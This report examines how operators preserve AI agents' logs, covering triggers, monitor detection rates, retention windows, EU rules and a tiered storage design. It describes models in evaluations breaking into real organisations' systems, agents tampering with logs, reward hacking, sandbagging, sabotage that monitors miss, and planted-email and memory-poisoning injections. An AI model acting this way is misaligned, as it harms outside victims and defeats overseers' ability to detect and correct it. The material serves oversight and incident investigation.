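A run's log begins with the first instruction, so saving the whole run usually gives a long enough pre-trigger window, unless the agent has a memory that carries over between runs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends documenting reads from and writes to this memory to help identify tampering. Suppose a planted instruction enters the memory on Monday and causes a payment on Thursday. Thursday's log may show the instruction but not where it came from. The trigger would also have to save Monday's run, much as Hindsight follows breadcrumbs to the other machines that handled a request.

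### Monitor scores

A monitor scores each run, and the operator saves the run if its score exceeds a threshold. Unlike a list of consequential actions, a monitor can take meaning into account. It may flag an email that shares a customer list with a stranger, even if the agent has permission to send it.

A monitor's accuracy is much harder to specify than a car accelerometer's. NHTSA could allow a 10 percent error in delta-V because suppliers knew how accurate their sensors were. A monitor's score is a model's judgement, and it may change if the operator updates the model or rewords its instructions. The same threshold can then lead to a different set of runs being saved.

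A monitor has to stop an agent during its run to prevent a leak, but it can still save the log an hour after the run ends if the operator has kept it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed sessions after they had ended. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to examine the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

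OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later system with more layers, meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. The first layer is a set of activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. For models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards.

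Monitoring in several layers can take less compute. According to Huo and colleagues, the log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and most of it is irrelevant to any given failure. Reading 100,000 such logs once would take 10 billion tokens. If a first check that uses little compute passed on only 2 percent of the logs, the more compute-intensive reviewer would read 200 million tokens.

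However, a later layer cannot catch a harmful run that an earlier one has dismissed. If two layers each catch 90 percent of the harmful runs they receive, together they catch only 81 percent of all harmful runs. To avoid losing the records of runs that later layers wrongly dismiss, an operator can save each run as soon as the first layer flags it and use the later layers to decide which saved runs people should read.

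Anthropic also runs monitors based on its models' internal activity. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, though the company's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

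A trigger for saving records can be less reliable than that, because other triggers may catch what it misses. An ordinary activity log contains only text, so if a monitor flags a run because of the model's internal activity, the operator has to save the monitor's finding as well. Otherwise, an investigator may see no reason for the flag.

### How many bad runs monitors find

Published detection rates range from about half to nearly all, depending on what the monitors were looking for. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, where an agent passes the check on its work without properly doing the task. GPT-5 caught about 98 percent of the cases but missed some subtle ones. The detection rate for sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability, was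 71 to 81 percent, and all of those cases were synthetic. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only two flags in five were correct.

Monitors did much worse in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), which tested them on long research transcripts containing 33 sabotage mechanisms. Two AI models, Astra and Fable 5.1, each audited every transcript twice. Each model at least partly identified 17 of the 33 mechanisms (52 percent). Teams of three to six people per transcript also found 17 when the researchers pooled their audits.

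With half credit for partial answers, Astra scored 42.4 percent, Fable 45.5 percent and the pooled human audits 47 percent. These scores imply that Astra fully identified 11 mechanisms, Fable 13 and the people 14. Comparing individual reports, the models probably outperformed people, even though they could not run experiments to check their suspicions. But both models missed nearly half of the mechanisms, and the paper concludes that they would not distinguish sabotaged from honest work well enough where sabotage is rarer.

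Monitors also have to distinguish misconduct from ordinary failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests this by having monitors of different capability judge saved runs. In one condition, the monitor sees the task and the agent's final report. In another, it also sees the host computer's complete log of actions and results. The study requires a monitor to flag no more than 20 percent of honest failures and to score a cheating run above a comparable honest failure at least 70 percent of the time. The more capable monitor was better at separating cheating from honest failure.

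The study counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. The separation matters because a monitor that flagged every failed run would catch many cheats and flag few honest successes, even if it couldn't recognise cheating. A false alarm on one in five honest failures would be too many for an operator who wants to accuse or block an agent, but probably acceptable for deciding which records to save, since failed runs are often worth studying anyway.

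None of these figures measures the detection rate an operator can expect in ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance which runs are harmful. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. It can count the misses on known incidents, but future incidents may look different. An audit of real traffic may find new kinds of misconduct, but if harmful runs are rare, a random sample of a thousand runs will probably contain none.

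### Ten harmful runs in 100,000

Suppose an operator's agents carry out 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. The trigger detects 90 percent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others:

10 × 0.90 = 9 harmful runs flagged

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 harmless runs flagged

The trigger flags about 1,009 runs, of which 9, or 0.9 percent, are harmful. Nearly all its flags are wrong despite its low false-alarm rate, because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones.

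If the operator used this trigger to block actions, it would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day to stop nine of the ten harmful ones. If the trigger only saves records, the legitimate tasks continue as normal and the operator still keeps the records of those nine harmful tasks. At an assumed five megabytes per run, the saved logs take up about 5 gigabytes a day, compared with 500 gigabytes for all the runs.

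Reading the saved records takes much more work than saving them. At ten minutes each, 1,009 runs would take 168 hours, a day's work for 21 people. The operator therefore needs a second ranking to choose which runs people read. The others are still worth saving because an investigator can return to them if a complaint arrives.

The false-alarm rate affects the workload far more than the detection rate does. To match the OpenTools ratio of three false alarms to two catches, a trigger that caught nine of the ten harmful runs could raise only 13 or 14 false alarms a day. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.014 percent, roughly a seventieth of the rate in the example. The study's 40 percent share of correct flags is therefore a poor guide to the share in an operator's own traffic, where misconduct may be much rarer.

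Lowering the threshold makes more sense for saving records than for blocking runs. If a lower threshold raised detection to 98 percent and false alarms to 10 percent, the trigger would flag about 10,009 runs a day. It would save the records of about 24 more harmful runs in a 30-day month and use 45 more gigabytes of storage a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on privacy, because the operator would keep the details of 9,000 more harmless tasks every day, including whatever customers had written.

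Available storage also matters. Space for 30,000 saved runs fills in about a month at the higher threshold and in three days at the lower one. After that, new false alarms replace older records, including those of harmful runs, as in a car whose memory holds three events.

Several triggers together miss fewer harmful runs than one alone. If a monitor misses 10 percent of harmful runs and a list of consequential actions misses 40 percent, together they miss 4 percent, provided their misses are unrelated. The true figure is probably higher, because a run that makes only routine calls and uses ordinary language is likely to escape both.

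### Comparing the agent's report with what happened

An agent's final report can be checked against other records. If the agent reports refunding 40 customers but the payment system shows 38 refunds, the difference can trigger preservation even if neither the agent nor its tools registered an error. Car recorders have no equivalent trigger. The closest parallel is the NTSB's Austin investigation, in which investigators compared a controller's recollection with the tower's radio recordings.

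Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe how to automate part of this check. Their example is an agent at a software company that investigates database failures without supervision. It records its own steps and reasons, while three separate programs record what it does:

- One sits between the agent and its tool servers, and logs every request and response.
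- One logs each command before the computer runs it.
- One watches the agent's working folders for new, changed and deleted files.

After the session, another program compares the agent's account with these logs. It looks for actions that the agent left out or invented, and for differences in tool names and inputs. For example, the agent may report a search in the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. The program then gives the run a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam propose this score to measure how far to trust the agent's record, but an operator could also use it to save every run that scores below a set value.

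In the email example, the trigger fires if the agent's report omits the message to the outsider, because the independent log contains that call. If the agent reports the message truthfully, the two records match and the trigger does not fire. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the method also can't verify the agent's stated reasons. It is better at detecting careless or incomplete reports than harmful actions that the agent openly describes.

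Checking the final state of a system takes more work than checking the agent's calls. A refund call may return a success code before the bank rejects the payment. To detect this, the operator must query the payment system later and know the correct balance. Huo and colleagues note that changes to files, databases and outside services are hard to validate even in testing. The check is easiest for tasks with countable results, such as refunds, and hardest for tasks such as writing advice, where the operator may have no correct answer to compare against.

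### Complaints and outside notices

People affected by an agent's mistake may recognise harm that no automatic trigger was designed to detect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models examine users' responses for signs of unknown kinds of AI misbehaviour. A user's complaint that the agent deleted the wrong folder is already in the conversation, so it can trigger preservation within seconds.

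The method works only if the person who is harmed is talking to the agent. In the email example, the supplier receives a normal reply and has no reason to complain. The customers whose details leaked are not part of the conversation, so they may suspect something only when strangers start to call them, and even then may not know which company lost their data.

Other organisations can also notice problems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected and contained an AI agent that had broken into its infrastructure, then disclosed the incident. After investigating, OpenAI found that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark, and had made them less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. An outside organisation can therefore disclose an incident before anyone knows which developer or run was responsible.

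This resembles the San Francisco near miss, which the NTSB learned of 46 hours later. The trigger itself takes few resources, but somebody has to receive the notice and find the right run among perhaps millions. A reference number in the complaint makes the run easy to find. If a customer knows only that their address leaked in the spring, the operator may have to search for every run that read it. The notice can also arrive after the operator has deleted the log.

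### A manual hold

With a manual hold, a person orders the operator's systems to keep certain records. This is like pulling a cockpit recorder's circuit breaker, except that the agent can keep recording new runs while the old ones are locked, so an unnecessary hold leaves no gap in later recordings.

A person can place a hold based on a suspicion too vague for an automatic rule. For example, someone may notice that an agent's refunds seem high this week without knowing which refund is wrong. They can hold every run by that agent since Monday, then release the harmless ones later.

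Experience with cockpit recorders suggests that written instructions are not enough. Alaska Airlines' manual included instructions for crews to pull the circuit breakers, but nobody did so after the Portland accident. An operator can make a hold more likely by putting a button in the tool that staff already use for complaints and letting any of them press it without a manager's approval. A second person can review the hold the next day, and if it was unnecessary, it will only have used some storage.

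A hold also has to cover more than the activity log. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents retain the following and make it available to investigators on request: activity logs, documentation of and access to the AI system, and information about the tools. If the company rewrites the agent's standing instructions a week after the leak, an investigator may no longer be able to tell how the original instructions contributed to it. Wang and colleagues also warn that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence.

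Several companies may hold the evidence. One may supply the model, another the email service and a third the customer database, and each deletes its records on its own schedule. A hold at one company preserves only that company's records, so the person who places it needs a list of the other companies to contact.

### Triggers outside the agent

Several of these triggers have a serious weakness because they rely on what the agent writes or controls, so the agent may influence them. The best remedy is to place as many triggers as possible outside the agent and give it no permissions over them.

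Separating the preservation trigger from the party being recorded is useful even when nobody means any harm. Preserving a cockpit recording often depends on the pilots whose actions investigators want to examine, whereas a car's air bag module locks the record without any action by the driver.

Vispute and Kadam apply the same principle to their three logs. The agent can read the log directory but cannot change it, and a separate process calculates the fidelity score. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of recording, which intercepts calls between an agent and other systems, from recording built into the agent's software. Built-in recording has direct access to details such as plans and reasoning. Interception captures only what passes between the agent and other systems, but does not depend on the agent's software. An investigator benefits from both, while a trigger that fires on payments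 or deletions needs only the calls.

By this standard, a stranger's complaint or a bank's rejection of a payment is highly independent of the agent. A refused permission is also independent if a separate system controls access. A monitor is less independent because much of what it reads comes from the agent. *Hacking or Just Failing?* reduces this dependence by marking the agent's text as untrusted and giving the monitor a log from the host computer.

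The monitor may be unreliable. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* concludes that developers must either be able to trust AI auditors or design the system to remain safe if they can't. A simple precaution is to let a monitor save a run but never cancel a save started by another trigger. A faulty monitor can then waste space or miss runs, but it can't delete evidence already saved because of an error or a complaint.

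Saved records need protection too. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of data leaks and attacks on the reporting infrastructure. A store of suspicious runs may contain passwords and private messages from all of them, so the operator should limit who can read the records as well as who can delete them.

An operator can also use head sampling, in which the system decides whether to save a run when it starts, regardless of what the agent then does. In the example of 100,000 runs a day, a 1 percent sample would save about 1,000 harmless runs daily but only one harmful run every ten days on average.

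## How long agent records last, and what is gone when they expire

If no trigger fires and nobody places a hold, an agent's activity log lasts only for the operator's standard retention window. That window then has to cover the lead-up to an incident and the delay before anyone detects it, a delay that exceeded six months in one known case. Some of the evidence may disappear long before anyone deletes the log.

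### What an investigator needs

Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EchoLeak, the planted-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and public advisories describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still can't tell why Copilot followed the hidden commands. It may have treated them as a request from the user, or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Clearer marking of outside text could prevent the first failure but would do little to prevent the second.

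To find out which it was, an investigator needs the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its output. They also need a record of Copilot's defences before and after the change to check the fix. The table takes the main items from Ezell and colleagues' list and adds ways each can disappear early.

| Part of the record | What it can explain | How it can disappear early |
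|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and user's prompts | Whether the agent did what people told it to do | The operator edits the instructions and keeps no old version |
| Outside content, such as web pages and emails | Whether somebody planted an instruction | The log holds only a link, and the page changes |
| Reasoning | Why the agent chose an action, as far as it wrote its reasons down | The operator saves only the final answers |
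| Tool calls and results | What the agent did and what it found | The log holds a status code without the content |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update introduced the fault | The provider withdraws the model |
| Tool state before, during and after the run | What the agent changed | The next action changes it again |

Each entry also needs a timestamp and an identifier for the component that produced it, because an agent may consist of several models, filters and ordinary programs.

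In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly do not count a log as recording a call's inputs and results if it contains only the call's identifier, time and status. If the log entry for an email shows only that the agent sent it successfully, an investigator can't tell who received it or whether a customer list was attached.

An agent's memory of earlier conversations belongs in the record too, because it can change the agent's behaviour even when the task and the tool results stay the same. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models questions about the American midterm elections, keeping the search results fixed but varying the stored notes about the user. Across 3,000 trials, a note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Someone with only the question, the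 search results and the answer would see that the answer favoured the publisher, but not why. Hagar's software therefore logs which notes it selects, how it words them and how they reach the model.

### What disappears before the deletion date

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long run fills the context, the agent's software makes room by dropping older text or replacing it with a summary, a step called compaction. In this respect, the context works like a loop buffer. The removed text may include the web page or instruction that caused the trouble.

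Compaction can also remove early steps from the log, depending on how the operator saves it. If the software logs every step as it happens, compaction removes nothing from the log. If it saves only the context at the end of the run, the early steps survive only in summary, or not at all. Even when the log contains every original step, an investigator can't tell what text the model still had available at a given step unless the log also includes the summaries.

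Compaction can change a model's behaviour. In a cybersecurity test that went wrong in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, and the software compacted its context twice. Anthropic later returned to many points in the stored transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged this at points shortly before the second compaction, but it did about 40 percent of the time at points shortly after. An investigator would need the text from before and after the compaction to explain the increase.

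Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during a run, and recommend storing all context in a tamper-proof form. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, in a summary of an investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction on Monday, and the attacker removes the instruction on Tuesday. If the log contains only the page's address, an investigator who opens the page on Friday will find nothing wrong. The operator can avoid this by saving a copy of the page when the agent reads it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, takes much less space than a copy. It can show that the page has changed, but it can't restore the old text.

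Repeating a run requires the same model, and most operators don't control how long it stays available. The provider may withdraw it, or update it without changing its name. Hagar notes that the model name in a request may not refer to a stable underlying model, so the name alone is weak evidence of which model was used.

The state of an agent's tools is often the first thing lost. In another of Anthropic's tests, the agent's target was a machine that ran for only 24 hours and shut down partway through the task. When researchers later replayed parts of the runs over several steps, they had to use a Claude model to simulate the tools' responses. Anthropic cautions that these responses could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

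An investigator can repeat a run faithfully only while all of these parts still exist:

usable window = min(log, model, outside content, tool state)

If the operator keeps the log for two years, the provider keeps the model for one, and a web page the agent read changes after a week with no saved copy, investigators have at most a week to test reliably whether the page caused the agent's calls. After that, they can still see from the log which calls the agent made.

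### Thirty days, two years or nothing

Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Detection triggered the longer period, which worked like the lock on a car's air bag record except that it expired.

The lock helps only if the provider flags the run within the default window. Flagging a 1 March run on 5 April, for example, would be too late.

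A usage policy is also a poor guide to which agent records matter. It governs what customers do with a model, but in many agent incidents the customer has done nothing wrong. If a planted email makes an agent leak a company's client list, the company running the agent is a victim. A check for forbidden uses might flag the leak, but the company shouldn't depend on that. The company can keep its own copy of everything it sends to and receives from the model, although the copy may lack reasoning that the provider doesn't share.

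Some customers' records aren't kept for even 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. The provider then can't review a run after it ends, so it has to detect any problem while the run is in progress. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases. They argue that strict criteria for these agreements could reduce some kinds of incidents, such as misuse. Such criteria would do less to prevent accidents, since an attacker can also trick a trustworthy customer's agent.

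The exception for legal requirements can also keep records past their usual deletion date. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats deleted by users, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The order stopped applying to new data that September.

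This order covered the conversations of millions of people who had no part in the case, whereas a hold on one suspicious agent might cover a few hundred runs. The order couldn't recover chats that OpenAI had already erased. It also couldn't preserve the chats of customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had none stored.

### Six months under European law

The European Union's AI Act sets a longer minimum for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An agent that answers supplier email would probably not count as high-risk, so the minimum would not apply to it.

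The logging duties are not yet in force. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to two later dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028** for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery

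They give 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. On those dates, the duty to report begins at least 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that would explain what happened. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models acknowledges that providers can't reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards.

The articles also don't specify how a log should record tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks that one agent delegates to another. An operator might therefore keep a log for the full six months and still lack the entry an investigator needs.

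Pustozerova and colleagues also object to the six-month period, arguing that it may pass before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has planted gradually. Suppose an attacker gets a harmless-looking note into an agent's memory in mid-January, another in mid-March and a third in mid-May. Together, they lead the agent to pay a false invoice in mid-August, and the company notices in mid-September. The lead-up, L, is seven months and the detection delay, D, is one, so the window has to be at least eight months. A six-month log would contain the payment and the May note, but not how the first note entered the memory. The March note would be at the edge of the log.

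They describe this as a risk but cite no measured case. In Anthropic's experience, detection alone can take more than six months, even when the harmful activity happens within a single run.

### Incidents that came to light months later

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration, and some models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three cases.

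OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found all three incidents, which involved six runs. By the time of its report, it had been able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

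The review had missed a set of transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The table shows how long each incident took to detect and whether the usual retention windows would have preserved its records until then. The delays are ranges because Anthropic gives only the month for some dates.

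| Incident | Run | Found | Delay | 30-day window | Six-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 85–114 days | too short | long enough |
| Internal research model | apparently June | 24 July | 24–53 days | probably too short | long enough |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182–242 days | too short | too short |

The June date is inferred from a reference to June 2026 in the model's reasoning about whether its surroundings were real. A 30-day log would still have held that run only if it took place on or after 24 June. Any January run was more than six months old by August, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the record shortly before it was needed. The two-year window would have covered every case.

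The review took a day to find the first three incidents, so almost all of the delay was time in which nobody had a reason to look. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. If that sample was 1 percent, for example, the chance that it included at least one of the seven runs in the four incidents was

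1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 7 percent

Because the transcripts still existed, Anthropic could apply a trigger that it had not thought of when the runs took place. A car's recorder does not allow this for events that missed its original trigger. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

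If Anthropic had used one of its monitors as an automatic trigger and saved only the runs it flagged, the company would probably have lost the record of the most serious case. When Anthropic later tested the monitor on that Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

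The delay was much shorter in the Hugging Face incident, which the victim noticed. OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July, according to Greenblatt, and disclosed it on 21 July, two weeks after it began.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It happened during an evaluation by the security company Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's tests, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). The disclosure date alone doesn't give the detection delay, which depends on when the run took place.

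A handful of incidents can't show how delays in discovering them are distributed, and log retention distorts the sample. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days can't find a 90-day-old incident by searching them. Unless a victim complains, the operator's statistics will include only short delays, so 30 days will seem long enough.

### What the full transcripts made possible

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In their reasoning, the models had often described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September, after further experiments, the company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that its earlier account had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

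A short summary of each run would not have been enough to correct that account. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the original run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to be from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison required both the complete tool results and the original reasoning.

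Other experiments restarted the model from a chosen action after changing one detail. When researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context and 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier. The researchers needed both the model and its context at that point in the run to do this.

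Anthropic also still had the early version of Opus 4.6 from the January incident, so it could ask the model who it thought owned the systems it was attacking. The model always answered that they were part of the exercise, either as targets built for it or as real systems whose owners were taking part. A customer investigating a run of the same age would have needed the provider's help, because only the provider had that version.

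### The case against keeping everything

Agents' logs often contain personal data, and European data protection law requires organisations to collect and keep only the personal data their purpose needs, a principle called data minimisation. Pustozerova and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied in depth how to balance data minimisation against the value of detailed logs to investigators. Logs also create a risk of surveillance. Staff may worry that a manager will read what they typed to an assistant, just as some pilots fear that employers will misuse cockpit recordings.

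An agent's log may contain data about people who never used the agent. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the users of a real company's app, and later their chat histories. Anthropic's transcripts may now contain that data, although those users had no dealings with Anthropic. Keeping the full record of an intrusion can therefore mean keeping a copy of the stolen data.

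A longer retention window also makes a breach worse. An operator with 100,000 runs a day holds records of 3 million runs with a 30-day window and 73 million with a two-year window, so someone who broke into the store would get about 24 times as much data.

Cost is a weaker objection as long as the logs are mostly text. At five megabytes per run, the 30-day store takes up 15 terabytes and the two-year store takes up 365. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, they would cost $300 and $7,300 a month. But if the agents worked through screenshots and each run took up 500 megabytes, the two-year store would cost $730,000 a month.

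Supporters of longer retention propose limiting who can see the records and which runs they cover. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacting the logs in incident reports and keeping complete versions for investigators who need them. Anthropic did something similar when it published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run. It had promised light redaction, and in July it held back the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

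Redacting the stored copy is riskier, because personal data may be the evidence. If an agent sends the customer list to a stranger, the stranger's address is the most important item in the log. The operator can give each address its own code, use that code wherever the address appears, and store the key elsewhere. An investigator can then still see that the list went to an address the agent had never used before, and can ask for the key if there is good reason.

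Operators can also restrict access to the complete records. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with them. Restricting access protects against casual reading and misuse by insiders. It is less effective against a skilled intruder and no defence against a court order, and only deletion protects against both.

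Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident to force the victim to reveal confidential information in its incident report. They suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to cover many cases. They also point to European aviation law, which requires incidents to be reported and identifying details to be removed.

The most practical compromise is to keep records longer only for risky uses. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases through a user's account or view weapons-related material, even if nobody has reported an incident. Anthropic's tests would have qualified, since the models were attempting to hack systems without the usual safeguards. A rule based on what an agent can access would also cover one that answers supplier email, which might not seem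 risky but could leak the customer list if it can both read the customer database and send messages outside the company.

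## A worked design: brief logs for all runs, full records for some

An operator can set more than one retention window, keeping a brief log of every run for a long time and full records of only a few. Suppose its agents carry out 100,000 runs a day and triggers flag 1 percent of them. Suppose also that the full record of a run, with all the text the model received and produced, takes up 5 megabytes and a brief log takes up 50 kilobytes.

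| What the operator keeps | For how long | Storage once full |
|---|---|---|
| Brief log of every run | 2 years | 3.65 TB |
| Full record of every run | 30 days | 15 TB |
| Full record of flagged runs, under a lock | 2 years | 3.65 TB |
| Total | | 22.3 TB |

Keeping every full record for two years would take 365 terabytes, about 16 times as much.

LangSmith, a commercial service that stores agents' traces, already has two of these tiers. It keeps each trace for 14 days by default, or for 400 days if the trace receives feedback, matches an automatic rule or enters a review queue (LangChain, *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?*).

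### What the brief log is for

The brief log must let staff find a run and see what the agent did, but leave out the text that makes full records large and sensitive. For each tool call, it can hold the tool's name, the target, the time, the result code and hashes of what the agent sent and received. It also needs the model version, the monitor's score and a list of the stored memories the agent read.

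Fifty kilobytes is enough for a brief log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder whose log takes 512 bytes per event, so 50 kilobytes holds about 97 events. The entries should have fixed fields because these make searches more precise. In the paper's test on an artificial log with a planted failure, a keyword search for one safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the corresponding field returned only the correct entry.

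Suppose an agent emails the customer list to a stranger on 1 March and no trigger fires. If a customer complains on 20 March, staff can search the brief logs for runs that read the list, find the email and lock the full record. If the complaint arrives on 1 May, the full record is gone. The brief log still shows when the agent sent the email and to which address, but not the planted instruction that caused it. Staff may find the supplier's original message in the company's mail system, and can then compare its hash with the one in the log to check whether it is the text the agent read.

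### How large full records are

The 5-megabyte assumption is plausible but uncertain. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) ran the same ten file-reading tasks on eight agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. One framework saved nothing, and the other seven each left an average of between 0.32 and 5.10 megabytes per task. In a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 kilobytes, but one in ten left about 81 megabytes or more.

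Total storage depends on the mean, which these large tasks raise. The quoting system had accumulated about 56 megabytes per round of work. At that size, the tiered design would take about 213 terabytes, and keeping everything would take nearly 4,100 terabytes.

Much of this is repetition. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again after every step, so doubling the length of a run can almost quadruple its record. In one test, an agent read the same 2-kilobyte status file 200 times and left 323 megabytes of records. Yu and colleagues stored each distinct piece of content once, which reduced the records by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7. They could still reconstruct the conversations as well as before. The 5.10-megabyte records from the LangGraph framework shrank to 0.50 megabytes. At that size, two years of full records for every run would take about 37 terabytes, and privacy would be the main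 reason to delete them.

A record's size is also a poor guide to its value as evidence. The frameworks CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK each left about a third of a megabyte per task, but only the SDK left enough to reconstruct what the model had received at each step.

### How many records the design loses

The operator loses a harmful run's full record if the triggers miss the run and nobody discovers it within the retention window:

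share lost = (1 − *p*) × P(D > W)

Here *p* is the share of harmful runs that the triggers catch at once, D is the detection delay for the others, and W is the window for unflagged full records. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, P(D > W) is e^(−W/60). With 90 percent caught and a 30-day window, the loss is

0.10 × e^(−30/60) = 0.10 × 0.607 ≈ 6.1 percent

| | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
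|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% caught at once | 40% | 30% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 90% caught at once | 7.9% | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 98% caught at once | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Total storage | 14 TB | 22 TB | 52 TB | 97 TB |

With ten harmful runs a day, a 30-day window loses about 18 records a month if the triggers catch 90 percent of those runs, and about 91 if they catch half.

In the 30-day design, the detection rate matters most. The loss grows fivefold when the rate falls from 90 to 50 percent, while doubling the mean delay to 120 days raises the loss only from 6.1 to 7.8 percent. Because published detection rates vary so widely, an operator that hasn't tested its own triggers can't tell which row of the table applies.

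With a 180-day window, very late discoveries matter just as much. Suppose one in five of the missed runs is discovered after more than 180 days, and the rest follow the same distribution as before. At 90 percent detection, the loss rises from 0.5 to 2.4 percent with a 180-day window, but only from 6.1 to 6.9 percent with a 30-day window.

Lengthening the window from 30 to 180 days takes another 75 terabytes, or $1,500 a month at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier. With a 30-day window, the triggers would have to catch 99.2 percent of harmful runs to reduce the loss as much. Adding storage is much easier than improving the triggers that much, but the operator would then hold 18 million full records instead of 3 million.

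The formula is probably too optimistic about the missed runs. If a monitor overlooks a run because everything in it seems routine, people are likely to overlook it too, so the delay for these runs may be much longer than the average for known incidents.

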